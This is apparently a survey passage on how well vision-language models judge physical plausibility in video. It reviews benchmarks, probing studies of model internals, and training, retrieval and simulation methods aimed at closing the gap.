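A few groups contain clips in which something breaks the rules, such as an illegal chess move or water filling a section it could not have reached. Qwen3.6-27B and two other models nearly always answered that nothing had gone wrong, and they found none of the 25 illegal chess moves. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and one of the Gemma models wrongly flagged most of the clean clips, accepting only 14% and 18% of them. Plausibility tests show the same trade-off between missed violations and false alarms.

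Hanif and colleagues tested no commercial models. They asked for the answer letter immediately and turned off written reasoning wherever the model allowed it. GPT-5.4's billiards results suggest that reasoning can matter a great deal on multi-step questions, so these scores may underestimate what the models they tested can do.

### Acting on the prediction

A model that can predict what a push will do should be able to choose the right push. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests this with six existing physics games and simulators. The model sees a picture of the scene and chooses an action, which a simulator carries out. If the action fails, the model sees what happened and may try again.

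- PHYRE: place a red ball so that its fall makes a green ball touch a blue one.
- I-PHYRE: remove blocks in the right order and at the right times so that the red balls drop into a pit.
- Kinetix: run motors and thrusters to bring two shapes together.
- Pooltool: pot the nine-ball at pool.
- Angry Birds: knock over structures with a slingshot.
- Cut the Rope: cut ropes and use props to deliver a sweet to a monster.

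The researchers simplified the controls because language models are poor at naming exact coordinates. In PHYRE, for instance, a model picks one of 25 grid squares and one of five ball sizes, giving 125 possible actions. They also labelled the movable parts in several of the games so that the main difficulty would not be finding them. They tested 17 models from 2023 to 2025 and a baseline that acts at random.

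Random actions were a hard baseline to beat. On PHYRE, OpenAI's o3 solved 2.87% of the tasks on its first attempt and 23.06% within ten, compared with 1.12% and 7.64% for random actions. Claude Sonnet 4 solved only 2.45% within ten attempts, which was worse than random. On I-PHYRE, o3 reached 81.67% within ten attempts, compared with 62.50% for random actions. Several of the open models scored below random on that benchmark.

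In the commercial games, human players succeeded at 64.71% of the Angry Birds levels and 41.36% of the Cut the Rope levels. The best models reached 41.2% and 26.1%, and random actions got 17.65% and 11.36%. Most of the models' failures came from bad timing or from doing things in the wrong order, such as cutting a rope before the sweet had gained enough speed.

Success rates also fell as the scenes became more complicated. In Kinetix, the highest success rate of any model was about 68% on small tasks, 50% on medium ones and 14% on large ones. The success rate of random actions also fell, from about 35% to 7%, so part of the drop comes from larger tasks having more ways to fail.

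A success after several attempts shows that the model found an action that works, but not that it predicted the result. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. At o3's first-attempt success rate of 2.87%, ten independent attempts would give about a 25% chance of success, close to its actual result of 23%.

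The formula's estimates are somewhat high, because some tasks are harder than others and extra attempts don't help much with the hardest. For the random baseline it gives 10.7% instead of the actual 7.64%. So o3 could have learned a little from its failures, but not much. Xu and colleagues likewise conclude that the models struggled to learn from failed attempts. A player with no grasp of physics could solve every solvable PHYRE task by trying all 125 actions, because the simulator computes the result of each one.

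In pool, GPT-4o-mini won every game, as did a human player, while random shots won 48% of games. But the models always hit the ball as hard as possible along the most direct path to a pocket. They rarely used side spin to change an angle, or top or bottom spin to control where the white ball stopped for the next shot. The starting layout never changed and GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same output each time, so it got a perfect score by repeating one lucky solution. New layouts for each game would have exposed this.

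A model's first attempts measure prediction better than its later ones, especially when compared with a random baseline, because the model has no feedback to copy from yet. Improvement over later attempts can measure learning, but only if the model beats repeated guessing and can apply what it found to a new layout.

A failure also doesn't necessarily mean that the model predicted wrongly, since it may foresee the right outcome and still choose a poor action. Xu and colleagues asked models to describe what their action would cause before taking it. This sometimes helped in PHYRE and I-PHYRE but often hurt in the more complex games. In some cases, the model described the desired outcome correctly, but its action did not produce it.

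## Whether strong language reasoning carries over to physical judgement

By the end of 2025, the leading language models could solve almost all the undergraduate physics problems they were tested on. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) gave several models exam-style problems from University College London and marked the working by hand. On 18 problems that relied mostly on text, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 100% in mechanics and ChatGPT-5.1 scored 100% in quantum mechanics. The team then wrote 15 new problems that required reading a diagram. On these, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% in mechanics and electromagnetism and 96.3% in quantum mechanics. With only five diagram problems per subject, these scores can't distinguish a very good model from an excellent one.

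If this ability carried over to watching events, a model that can calculate the path of a rebounding ball should notice when a ball rolls through a brick. Two further tests help check this for the same models. *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 11,586 olympiad-level problems with diagrams. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) uses simulated videos in which the viewer has to follow a ball under one of three identical cups, or one of three face-down cards, through five swaps.

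| Model | Course mechanics with diagrams | Olympiad problems | Simulated video | Guessing on the video test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 10.4% | 53.2% (IntPhys 2, held-out set) | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | not reported | 56.1% (IntPhys 2, held-out set) | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 21.8% | 34% (cups and cards) | 33% |

Gemini 3 Pro solved every mechanics problem but could only guess where the ball was after the cups moved. The tests differ in more than subject, though, because exam diagrams are still and label the relevant quantities, while the cups look alike and move for ten seconds.

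The olympiad column also shows a limit to the models' strength in written physics. The best model in PhysElite, Grok-4.2, got 33.7% of the final answers right, compared with 48.5% for 15 prize-winning students. Most of the difficulty is in the derivation. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 26.2% without the diagrams, ahead of GPT-5.2 (24.0%) and Gemini 3 Pro (21.8%), which received them. The benchmark has no scores for GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5.

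### Whether the same models lead on both

Four models appear in both PhysElite and the benchmark in *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which uses real footage and AI-generated clips and is divided into perception, reasoning about events and judging plausibility. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Olympiad problems | Perception in video | Reasoning about events in video |
|---|---|---|---|
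| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 55.2 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0 | 64.1 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.9 | 54.4 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.6 | 42.2 | 46.7 |

GPT-5.2 solved 50% more olympiad problems than Qwen3-VL-32B but scored almost six points lower on reasoning about events. The entire gap comes from one task, putting four shuffled frames back in order, where GPT-5.2 scored 41% and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 70%. Without that task, both models score about 52%. For this pair, a large lead in written physics did not carry over to reasoning about events, but four models are too few to estimate a correlation between the two skills.

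Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *NewtPhys*. They rebuilt real places in 3D, used a physics simulator to drop scanned household objects into them, and generated 141,000 four-option questions. Of the 56 vision-language models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 scored highest. Most of the others scored 25% to 35%, and random guessing would score 25%.

For 41 of the models, Cavada and colleagues compared these scores with averages on eight popular general benchmarks. The correlation was 0.72 for questions about spatial layout, but only 0.36 for collisions and other mechanics and 0.39 for materials. The general averages therefore account for about an eighth of the variation in mechanics scores. The correlation is weak partly because scores bunched just above chance leave little variation to explain. The materials questions are also a poor guide to intuitive physics,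 because they ask for quantities such as density and stiffness, which a person may be unable to estimate even if they know that balls don't pass through bricks.

### The same events in words

Jassim and colleagues tried to separate language from vision more directly. They replaced the videos in GRASP's physics level with written descriptions of the events and asked the models to judge those. GPT-4 got 75.0% right, the two versions of Video-LLaMA got 49.8% and 53.7%, and Video-LLaMA2 got 51.9%.

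Video-LLaMA also failed when it was given written descriptions instead of videos, so its failure on the videos is weak evidence about its vision. GPT-4 scored 75% on the descriptions, not far below the 80% that people scored on the videos. But whoever wrote the descriptions had already done most of a viewer's work by picking out the wall, following the ball and recording where it stopped. GPT-4's score therefore estimates how well a 2023 language model could handle GRASP's physics once someone else had watched the video.

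GPT-4 also had no video score to compare with its text score. The test shows that a language model can know most of the relevant physics, but not whether it can apply that knowledge to what it sees.

### What *Pixels to Principles* found inside the models

Ballout and colleagues tried to find where a model loses the information. They tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and nine open models with 0.5 to 78 billion parameters, drawn from the LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL 2.5 families. The open models answered by free writing, by a comparison of answer probabilities, and by the same comparison after a description of the video. Their perception scores had varied widely across these three methods.

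None of the models averaged more than about 54% on GRASP's physics level, where Gemini scored 53.7%. The largest Qwen model reached 99.7% on basic perception, well above the best averages for the largest LLaVA (76.4%) and InternVL (74.8%) models.

The researchers also asked the three largest models to describe an implausible video in which an orange ball rolls up a plank without slowing down. All three invented details or missed something essential. On a general leaderboard, however, Qwen 2.5 VL scored nearly 50 points higher than PandaGPT, one of the 2023 models that failed GRASP.

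Ballout and colleagues then trained probes on the models' internal activity. They recorded this activity as it left the vision encoder, after the projection layer, and at the last layer of the language model, once with a short prompt and once with a long one. The long prompt explained what counts as a violation, such as a dropped ball stopping in midair. They averaged each video's vectors into one and trained a small network on 80% of the videos to label them plausible or implausible. They used 10% of the videos to tune the network and 10% to test it.

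| Test | Result of the probes |
|---|---|
| GRASP, shape and movement | 100% at every point in every model |
| GRASP, physics level, vision features | 85.0% for InternVL 2.5 (78B), 80.2% for LLaVA-OneVision (0.5B), 70.8% for Qwen 2.5 VL (7B) |
| IntPhys 2 | Chance at every point in every model |

On GRASP's physics level, probes on the vision encoder outperform probes on the language model in all nine models, even with the long prompt. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the encoder captures what makes a GRASP video implausible but the language model fails to use it. If they are right, the language model's knowledge of physics is sound, but the model does not apply it to the information from the encoder.

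### Did the encoder capture the event?

The 85% is weaker support for that conclusion than it appears. InternVL 2.5 encodes each frame separately, so averaging its vectors gives the same result whatever order the frames come in. The probe therefore could not distinguish a ball rolling up a ramp from one rolling down it, and must have relied on information that doesn't depend on the order of the ten frames.

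GRASP contains many cues that a probe can use without understanding physics, because each of its 16 tests repeats one set-up 256 times. A random 80% training split gives the probe about 205 examples of each set-up. In the test with two walls, a ball resting against the second wall is always implausible, so the probe can learn to reject that picture without learning that the first wall should have stopped the ball. In the low-screen test, it can also use the height of the screen. Ballout and colleagues found that the vision features cluster by test, which makes such rules easy to learn. It would be fairer to train the probe on 15 tests and evaluate it on the sixteenth.

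Cavada and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to estimate gravity from the features of ten vision models, using only videos with Earth gravity. When they varied gravity in new videos, the probes still got its direction right, but the error in its strength more than doubled for half of the models. The probes had apparently learned the strength of Earth's gravity rather than how to infer gravity from motion.

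The matched quadruplets of IntPhys 2 block simple cues of this kind, which may be why the probes fell to chance there. That doesn't mean the encoder missed the events. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) warns that a near-chance probe on averaged features shows that the probe recovered little information, not necessarily that the information is absent. The study retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure its score when there is nothing to learn, and kept all views of an object on the same side of the train-test split.

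Order-sensitive probes do better on IntPhys 2. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* kept the four videos of each scene together when splitting the data. The table gives the paper's strict scene-level score, on which guessing gets about 17%.

| Encoder | Averaged features, linear probe | Probe that keeps the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% |
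| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% |

The exact figures are uncertain because the test set had only 51 scenes, the researchers report the best layer for each model, and V-JEPA 2's score varied by about 12 points between training runs. Still, an encoder can clearly retain information that averaging hides. However, these encoders were trained on video, whereas InternVL's handles single images, so information that one retains may not be retained by the other.

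Probes also find information that a model doesn't use by itself. On pairs drawn from GRASP, InfLevel and IntPhys, a probe on V-JEPA got both videos right 95.0% of the time. V-JEPA's own surprise measure reached only 62% to 66% on GRASP and InfLevel pairs. The probe was trained on about 3,000 pairs showing the same kinds of scene.

### Losses between the encoder and the answer

The clearest evidence that the language side loses something comes from an easier question, whether a ball in GRASP is moving. Probes at the last layer of the language model detected this with 100% accuracy, while the largest InternVL, asked directly, answered correctly 49.7% to 67.2% of the time, depending on the method. The information had passed through the projection and most of the language model, but the answers often didn't reflect it. The probe's test set was only about 13 videos, but a comparison of playing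 speeds in the V-JEPA-LM study found the same kind of gap.

The projection layer may also cause some of these failures. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information it discards by checking whether images that were close neighbours before projection remained so afterwards, and by trying to reconstruct the original vectors from the projected ones. Poorly reconstructed patches reliably coincided with questions the models got wrong. In *Pixels to Principles*, projection lowered probe accuracy in most models but raised it in two, the 2-billion- and 78-billion-parameter versions of InternVL 2.5. One of these two models has the best-scoring encoder, yet it still answered at about chance.

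The language-layer probes could also score lower without any loss of physical information. The clusters by test fade as the features pass through the model, so if the vision probes owe part of their 85% to recognising which test an example comes from, the language-layer probes lose that advantage. Ballout and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say exactly how the information goes missing.

### Expectations that override the video

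A model can rely too heavily on how physical scenes usually end. Zhao and colleagues showed GPT-4o a video in which dominoes fall although the ball never touches them, and it explained the fall by a transfer of kinetic energy. In another video, the ball visibly misses and the dominoes stay up, but GPT-4o still described the usual collision.

Two small pilots tested the open model VideoLLaMA3. When asked about the ball and the dominoes in a single frame, the model correctly reported the gap, so it could see the decisive fact. After training on questions about physics knowledge, it gave a more elaborate account of the collision that hadn't happened. One example is weak evidence, but it runs against the hope that learning more physics through language improves physical judgement.

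On the full test of 168 pairs, GPT-4o got both videos in a pair right 31.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.7%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar mistake on exam problems. In one diagram that Donaldson and colleagues used, a horizontal force acts on a block on a slope. The models sometimes treated the force as parallel to the slope, as in the standard textbook problem, and then did the wrong calculation.

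Zhang, Cheng and Peng (2026), in *InfiniteWorld*, tested expectations on a larger scale by simulating worlds with different physical laws. They changed the direction or strength of gravity, the friction, the bounciness of objects or the air resistance, or made moving objects drift sideways. The 15,229 questions ask, for example, which law has changed or how high each bounce is relative to the last. Each question has several versions with the same wording: without video, with the frames in order, with the frames shuffled, and with frames that Nvidia's Cosmos re-rendered from the scene's depth.

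| Model | Question only | Frames in order | Frames shuffled | Re-rendered, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.65 | 55.90 | 43.75 | 47.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.12 | 44.84 | 35.38 | 38.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.41 | 47.54 | 45.35 | 42.68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.48 | 43.15 | 41.41 | 40.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.93 | 27.68 | 27.26 | 29.55 |

The frames helped 16 of the 17 models, so these models do use visual input. But Qwen3.8-27B was far more accurate on scenes that followed Earth's physics than on altered ones, and its most common answer to an altered scene was that nothing had changed. It still gave that answer after Zhang and colleagues moved the option to a different place in the list, which rules out a simple preference for a position. Judging an altered scene normal is much the same error as judging an implausible video plausible.

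In NewtPhys, 12 of 31 models did better when the researchers covered the object the question was about. Most of the 12 had more than 13 billion parameters. A model can give a sensible estimate of a board game's mass without a picture, and seeing the object apparently made these models' answers worse.

Expectations about normal physics can't fully explain the models' errors. Some models err in the other direction, such as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which rejected most of the clean clips in the gears-and-jugs tests. LLaVA-1.5's tendency to say "yes" extended to still images with no physics in them, so part of what looks like an expectation of normal physics may be a general tendency to agree.

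### Too few frames, or too little memory

Sparse frame sampling may explain some failures, but several experiments suggest that more frames alone wouldn't fix the low scores. Bordes and colleagues found that most models did worse on IntPhys 2 when given more frames. In *PhyGround* (2026), researchers had three models rate the physics of AI-generated videos at one, two, four and eight frames per second, and agreement with human ratings barely changed. They caution that four frames per second can still miss very fast events. In *Beyond Static Vision* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 scored about the same with three frames as with six, though that range is too narrow to prove much.

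How a model uses the order of the frames seems to matter more. Shuffling the frames in InfiniteWorld lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 12 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 9, but no open model lost more than about three. The open models mostly treated the video as an unordered set of pictures. They also had to answer within 256 tokens, while the GPT models had 16,000, so the difference may be partly because the GPT models had more tokens to reason with.

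The shell games test memory more severely. Liu and Lee made each swap last two seconds so that even a model receiving one frame per second would get the minimum it needs. Most models were nearly perfect with no swaps, but their accuracy fell sharply after one swap, and after a few more they were guessing, even with only two cups. Models that reasoned at length wrote orderly lists of swaps, and their logic was sound, but the swaps they listed often did not match the video.

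An older set of filmed cup games had hidden this weakness because some of the cups were transparent or looked different from the others. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the full set but 31% on the clips with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap.

Liu and Lee also proved that a transformer (the kind of network behind these models) can't track five or more identical objects through videos of arbitrary length in a single pass, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. The model has to write down intermediate positions. The proof doesn't cover tracking two cups, which current models also fail at, but it means that some physical judgements will always need intermediate steps. When Liu and Lee fine-tuned an open model to write out each object's path, it scored above 90%.

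This kind of memory matters for IntPhys 2, where objects move behind occluders, and for much of GRASP. But a lack of it can't explain failures on GRASP tests where everything stays visible, such as one in which a ball rolls up a ramp without slowing.

### Unfamiliar rendering

Of the five explanations, the artificial look of the videos has the least support. The large Qwen model scored 99.7% on basic perception in the same plain Unity scenes where it couldn't judge physics. In InfiniteWorld, 16 of 17 models scored higher on the raw simulator frames than on the Cosmos versions, which should look more like filmed footage. But Cosmos can also blur or alter something the question depends on, which weakens this comparison.

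Models still have difficulty with real footage. In PhysVista, which uses real and AI-generated clips rather than simulator videos, GPT-6 Sol chose the right continuation of an event 46.7% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 58.5% of the time. Models generally did better on the real clips than on the AI-generated ones. The gap was small for spatial layout and larger for prediction, where physical errors in a generated clip would matter most.

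Rendering probably lowers scores by a few points on some tests. It may matter more for predictive video models, since AVJ-WM did well on filmed impacts but badly on rendered ones.

### What larger and newer models change

Results on individual scenes, which the averages in *Pixels to Principles* hide, give some support to the hope that scale will close the gap. The largest InternVL got 97.7% on the support test, and Qwen 2.5 VL, with only 7 billion parameters, got 68.9% on one of the tests of gravity and inertia. Random guessing on 256 videos has a standard error of about three points, so neither result is luck, even allowing for the hundreds of combinations of model, method and test. A single late frame is enough to decide the support test, so InternVL could at least judge a physical situation when one picture held all the evidence.

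Increasing a model's size does not reliably improve its physical judgement. On IntPhys 2, the largest InternVL did slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter version. In InfiniteWorld, the 32B version of Qwen3-VL scored 12 points higher than the 2B version, but the 32B version of Qwen2.5-VL was no better than the 7B one. In PhyGround, an untuned 27-billion-parameter model was further from the human ratings than a 9-billion-parameter model trained on such ratings. Among the open models in NewtPhys, the worst and best groups differed by 16 points on mechanics and 13 on materials, compared with 20 to 50 on the other categories.

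New generations have done more. PhysVista includes two pairs of successive models, and the table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Task in PhysVista | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put shuffled frames in order | 41.3 | 82.7 | 52.0 | 90.7 |
| Explain the mechanism | 56.8 | 77.6 | 68.8 | 77.1 |
| Predict what comes next | 48.1 | 46.7 | 48.1 | 58.5 |
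| Say what would happen if a condition changed | 33.6 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 49.6 |
| Compare the plausibility of two videos | 51.0 | 54.0 | 38.0 | 57.0 |

Frame order, which GPT-5.2 did badly on, is now nearly solved. Prediction scores have improved much less, and with about 135 questions, even Claude's ten-point gain could be partly noise. The last row includes pairs of equally plausible real videos, and models tended to pick one anyway.

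Given these gains, and the scores of around 75% that GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon reached on IntPhys 2, the diagnosis in *Pixels to Principles* may not hold for current systems. The newest models it tested date from early 2025. Outsiders can't repeat its probes on closed models because they have no access to the models' internal activity.

An evaluator could run the GRASP description test on a current model by presenting every event twice, once in words and once as video. If the model judged 95% of the descriptions correctly but only 75% of the videos, it would understand the physics but be losing information about the event somewhere between the frames and its answer. If it scored about 75% on both, improving its vision would be the wrong thing to work on.

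## Training and simulators that try to close the gap

Some researchers have tried to raise these scores by training a model further. Others leave the model unchanged and give it help while it answers, such as worked examples or a simulator. Both approaches also test what the model lacked. For example, if a written description of the video raises the score, the model probably knew some of the physics but had trouble extracting the facts from the frames.

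A higher score can have quite different causes, and accuracy alone doesn't separate them.

| Why the score rose | Evidence that would point to this |
|---|---|
| The model acquired an expectation, such as that bricks stop balls | It also does better on new scenes, from other simulators or cameras, with other questions |
| The model learned the format of the test | It does better only on items like its training items, or it changes how often it says "yes" without telling the two kinds of video apart |
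| A tool solved the problem | The gain disappears without the tool, and the remaining mistakes start in the tool's output |

### Training on matched videos

Zhao and colleagues blame the failures on expectations that override the video, so they trained two open models to report what is visible before judging it. They used 660 pairs of four-second clips from PriorPair and kept the other 168 for testing. Each training video came with an answer in three parts: an observation, an attribution and a verdict. In one pair, a ceramic mug turns under a strong lamp but casts no shadow in one of the videos. For that video, the observation is that the shadow is missing, the attribution is that ceramic blocks light, and the verdict is that the video is physically invalid. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the answers and experts corrected them.

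The training changed the projection layer and the language model but not the vision encoder. Each update used both videos of a pair so that shared features, such as the background, would not favour either answer. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| | InternVL2.5-8B, before | After | VideoLLaMA3-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorPair, single videos | 55.95 | 71.43 | 56.25 | 67.86 |
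| PriorPair, both videos of a pair | 13.10 | 45.83 | 13.69 | 41.67 |
| IntPhys 2 main set, all videos | 50.20 | 51.09 | 49.01 | 52.27 |
| IntPhys 2, possible videos | 93.48 | 45.45 | 80.24 | 54.74 |
| IntPhys 2, impossible videos | 6.92 | 56.72 | 17.79 | 49.80 |

Neither model was trained on IntPhys 2, so the last three rows test transfer. The class gap shrank from 86.56 points to 11.26 for InternVL2.5 and from 62.45 to 4.94 for VideoLLaMA3, which supports Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the reduction in bias carries over to a new benchmark. But the models' ability to tell possible videos from impossible ones hardly changed. After training, InternVL2.5 no longer called nearly every video possible, but it gave that label to 45% of the possible videos and 43% of the impossible ones, which is close to chance. VideoLLaMA3's accuracy of 52.27% is a little better, but random guessing on 1,012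 videos would do at least that well about one time in 13.

To examine the large gain on PriorPair, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge whether InternVL2.5's written observations mentioned the decisive fact in the 127 test videos that break physics. They did for 9 videos before training and 39 after. The trained model correctly rejected 56 of the 127 videos, but only 34 of those verdicts followed a correct observation, and in the other 22 cases the model had not described what was wrong.

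Some of the gain is also specific to the type of question. PriorPair has a second kind of pair, in which both videos are physically possible and the model must say whether an expected event happened, such as a hammer breaking a pane of glass. Training on only one kind of pair made the model worse at the other kind than it was without training. Training on verdicts, without the observations or the pairing, produced about half of the full gain, raising the share of pairs in which the model got both videos right to 29.17%.

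Editing tools or video generators made the implausible videos, so the model may also have learned to recognise the traces those tools leave. Three experts looked for unintended cues, but a model can use cues that people don't notice. Zhao and colleagues could check by showing the trained model AI-generated videos of ordinary events. If it rejected many of them, it would be detecting generated footage rather than violations of physics.

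### Looking up similar cases

PhysMRV, which Wang and colleagues tested on GRASP and IntPhys 2, gives the model relevant examples without changing the model itself. The examples come from a training set that Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) built in *TRAVL* to teach models to spot implausible events. The set has 3,482 videos and 19,708 question-answer pairs. About half of the videos are ordinary clips, and most of the rest are physically incorrect clips made by video generators.

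Wang and colleagues turned this set into a searchable memory. Qwen3-VL-8B captioned each video and listed its physical events, including the objects involved and how their state changed. GPT-5.5 assigned each question to one of 15 families of rules, such as support or solid barriers, and listed signs that a rule holds or fails. For a new video, the system finds the 50 memories with the most similar captions and questions, ranks them by how well their events match the new video's, and keeps three from different rule families. The model then answers using a prompt that contains the new video's caption and events and the three sets of rules.

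The memory contains no videos from GRASP or IntPhys 2, so the model can't have learned their format from it. The table shows how Qwen3-VL's balanced accuracy changed with the help it received.

| What Qwen3-VL received besides the video | GRASP, physics level | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.36 | 49.90 |
| Three random memories | 49.88 | 49.80 |
| Three matched memories | 53.86 | 50.40 |
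| A caption of the video | 55.42 | 52.17 |
| Everything in PhysMRV | 57.98 | 53.95 |

Unlike the training on PriorPair, this help made the model better at telling plausible videos from implausible ones. Without it, Qwen3-VL called 95% of GRASP's plausible videos and 98% of its implausible ones plausible. With it, those rates fell to 66% and 50%. On IntPhys 2, the difference between the two rates grew from zero to about eight percentage points.

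The caption alone accounted for seven of the 9.6 points gained on GRASP. A model from the same family wrote it from the same video, so this kind of model could already extract the useful information, and putting it into words made it easier to use. Matched memories also helped, but random ones barely did, so the gain did not come just from a longer prompt.

Wang and colleagues also used ImplausiBench, a benchmark that Motamed and colleagues built from 150 real videos. A video generator produced a second version of each from the same first frame, with a clear physical violation such as an object that floats or splits in two. Both versions have the same question, with seven options: three plausible accounts of what happened, three implausible ones and "None of the above". Motamed and colleagues gave the questions to language models without the videos and rewrote the options until the models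 could no longer find the answer from the wording.

PhysMRV raised Qwen3-VL's score on ImplausiBench from 55% to 59% (165 to 177 correct answers). InternVL3.5's score rose from 54.33% to 58.33%, even though it recognised fewer of the implausible videos as implausible (28.7%, down from 32.1%). Every implausible video is AI-generated and every plausible one is real, so a model could narrow the options by spotting generated footage. Both models evidently did little of this, since they judged about 70% of the generated videos plausible.

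PhysMRV supplies the rules as text, so the higher scores don't show that the model has acquired any expectations of its own. Retrieving a false rule, such as "solid balls pass through walls", would test how far the model depends on the supplied rules. If it then accepted a ball passing through a wall, which it would otherwise have rejected, it would be applying whatever rule it was given.

### Practising with blocks

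Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested a simple version of the idea that models, like children, need to act on objects to learn how they behave. Qwen3-VL-8B saw simulated pictures of towers of two to four coloured cubes, with one cube out of place, either off-centre at the top or on the floor beside the tower. The model had to answer with one number to move the cube sideways, or two numbers to move it sideways and up. In another task, it only had to judge whether the tower was stable.

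The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The model gave 16 answers to each picture and received a reward for each. A move that left the tower stable earned 20 × *e*^(−*d*²), where *d* is the cube's distance from the ideal position, so a perfect move earned 20 and a stable move half a unit off earned about 15.6. A move that left the tower unstable received nothing or a small penalty. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the model by showing them the correct answers instead. Each model trained on one task for 10,000 steps and was then tested on all the tasks.

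| Practised | Tested on | Trial and error | Shown the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stability | The same task | 94.3% | 96.9% |
| Moving the top cube | The same task | 20.0 out of 20 | 20.0 out of 20 |
| Moving the top cube | Judging stability | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Moving the top cube | Moving the floor cube sideways | −0.2 out of 20 | −0.3 out of 20 |
| Moving the floor cube sideways and up | Moving it sideways only | 5.4 out of 20 | 19.3 out of 20 |
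| Judging stability | 100 photographs of real towers | 60% | 59% |

Both kinds of training worked almost perfectly on the practised task, but neither produced a general skill. The model that had learned to centre the top cube couldn't centre one on the floor, where the only difference is that the correct number is larger. The model that had practised giving two numbers often gave two when the question asked for one. It scored 12.8 when only its usable answers were counted, so part of its low score came from answering in the wrong format.

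Trial and error did better in only one result, the 78.8% on judging stability after practice at moving the top cube. The text of the paper gives 62.4% for both methods, however, so the size of that advantage is unclear. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found another sign of a shared skill in an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B: a copy that had practised moving the top cube later learned to judge stability in fewer steps than an untrained copy. But when they extended its practice to 48,000 steps, it fitted the reward of the practised task more closely and transferred less.

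Before any training, probes could recover the tower's stability and the cube's offset from the model's internal activity. This is weaker evidence of physical knowledge than it sounds, because a few pixels along the middle of the picture reveal both. The probe result does mean that the untrained model's mistakes on these towers weren't due to missing visual information.

The practice also involved little interaction. The model gave one answer, received one number and never saw the tower stand or fall. In another version, it saw two earlier moves and their results, but it hadn't chosen those moves, and the skill still didn't transfer to the single-picture task. A child who pushes a block, by contrast, watches what happens and pushes again. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding a model's answers is not enough, but it provides little evidence about what a model would learn from a long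 series of its own actions and their visible results.

### Descriptions written by a smaller model

In *Physics Context Builders*, Balazadeh, Ataei and colleagues (2024) trained PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to describe physical scenes. They used a simulator to produce the training material because it records where every object is and what it hits. A larger model such as GPT-4o then received the question, the picture or video, and PaliGemma's description.

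One of their tests, Falling Tower, is to predict whether a stack of objects will stay up. It includes simulated pictures and 20 photographs of 3D-printed objects.

| Tower stability | Simulated, alone | Simulated, with description | Real, alone | Real, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 85.1% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.1% | 84.7% | 36.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 84.9% | 60.0% | 57.9% |

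With descriptions, three models of differing ability all scored about 85% on the simulated towers. PaliGemma scored 87.6% when trained to answer the questions itself. Most likely, the small model had worked out whether the tower would fall, and the larger ones repeated its conclusion. Deleting every statement about stability from the descriptions would test this. If GPT-4o still scored 85% from the positions of the objects alone, it would be doing the physics itself. The gain on real photographs is hard to judge because GPT-4o's 15-point improvement is a difference of three pictures.

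The researchers also trained PaliGemma on different kinds of question. After training only on descriptive questions, such as how many objects a picture contains and which is above which, it answered all of those correctly, but its score on tower stability was unchanged at 39.1%. For this small model, seeing the tower accurately was not enough to predict whether it would fall. Training on stability questions raised the stability score to 86.5%.

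Descriptions helped less on CLEVRER, the benchmark of colliding objects. GPT-4o improved from 30.7% to 41.6% of explanatory questions fully right when given descriptions, and from 18.7% to 28.2% of counterfactual ones. PaliGemma, trained directly on CLEVRER's questions, got 68.4% of the counterfactual ones. Descriptions written as a story worked better than frame-by-frame lists of positions and speeds, with which GPT-4o got 19.2% of the counterfactual questions. Balazadeh and colleagues didn't test predictive questions, since their small model describes only what a video has shown.

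### Rebuilding the video as a simulation

*PhysMind* gives a language model, by default Gemini 3 Flash, a simulation of the scene instead of a description. One program finds and tracks every object in the video, and others estimate depth and build a 3D shape for each object. The system then searches for the starting speeds, friction, bounciness and relative masses that best reproduce the observed motion. The language model can inspect the simulation, run it past the end of the video, or remove an object and run it again.

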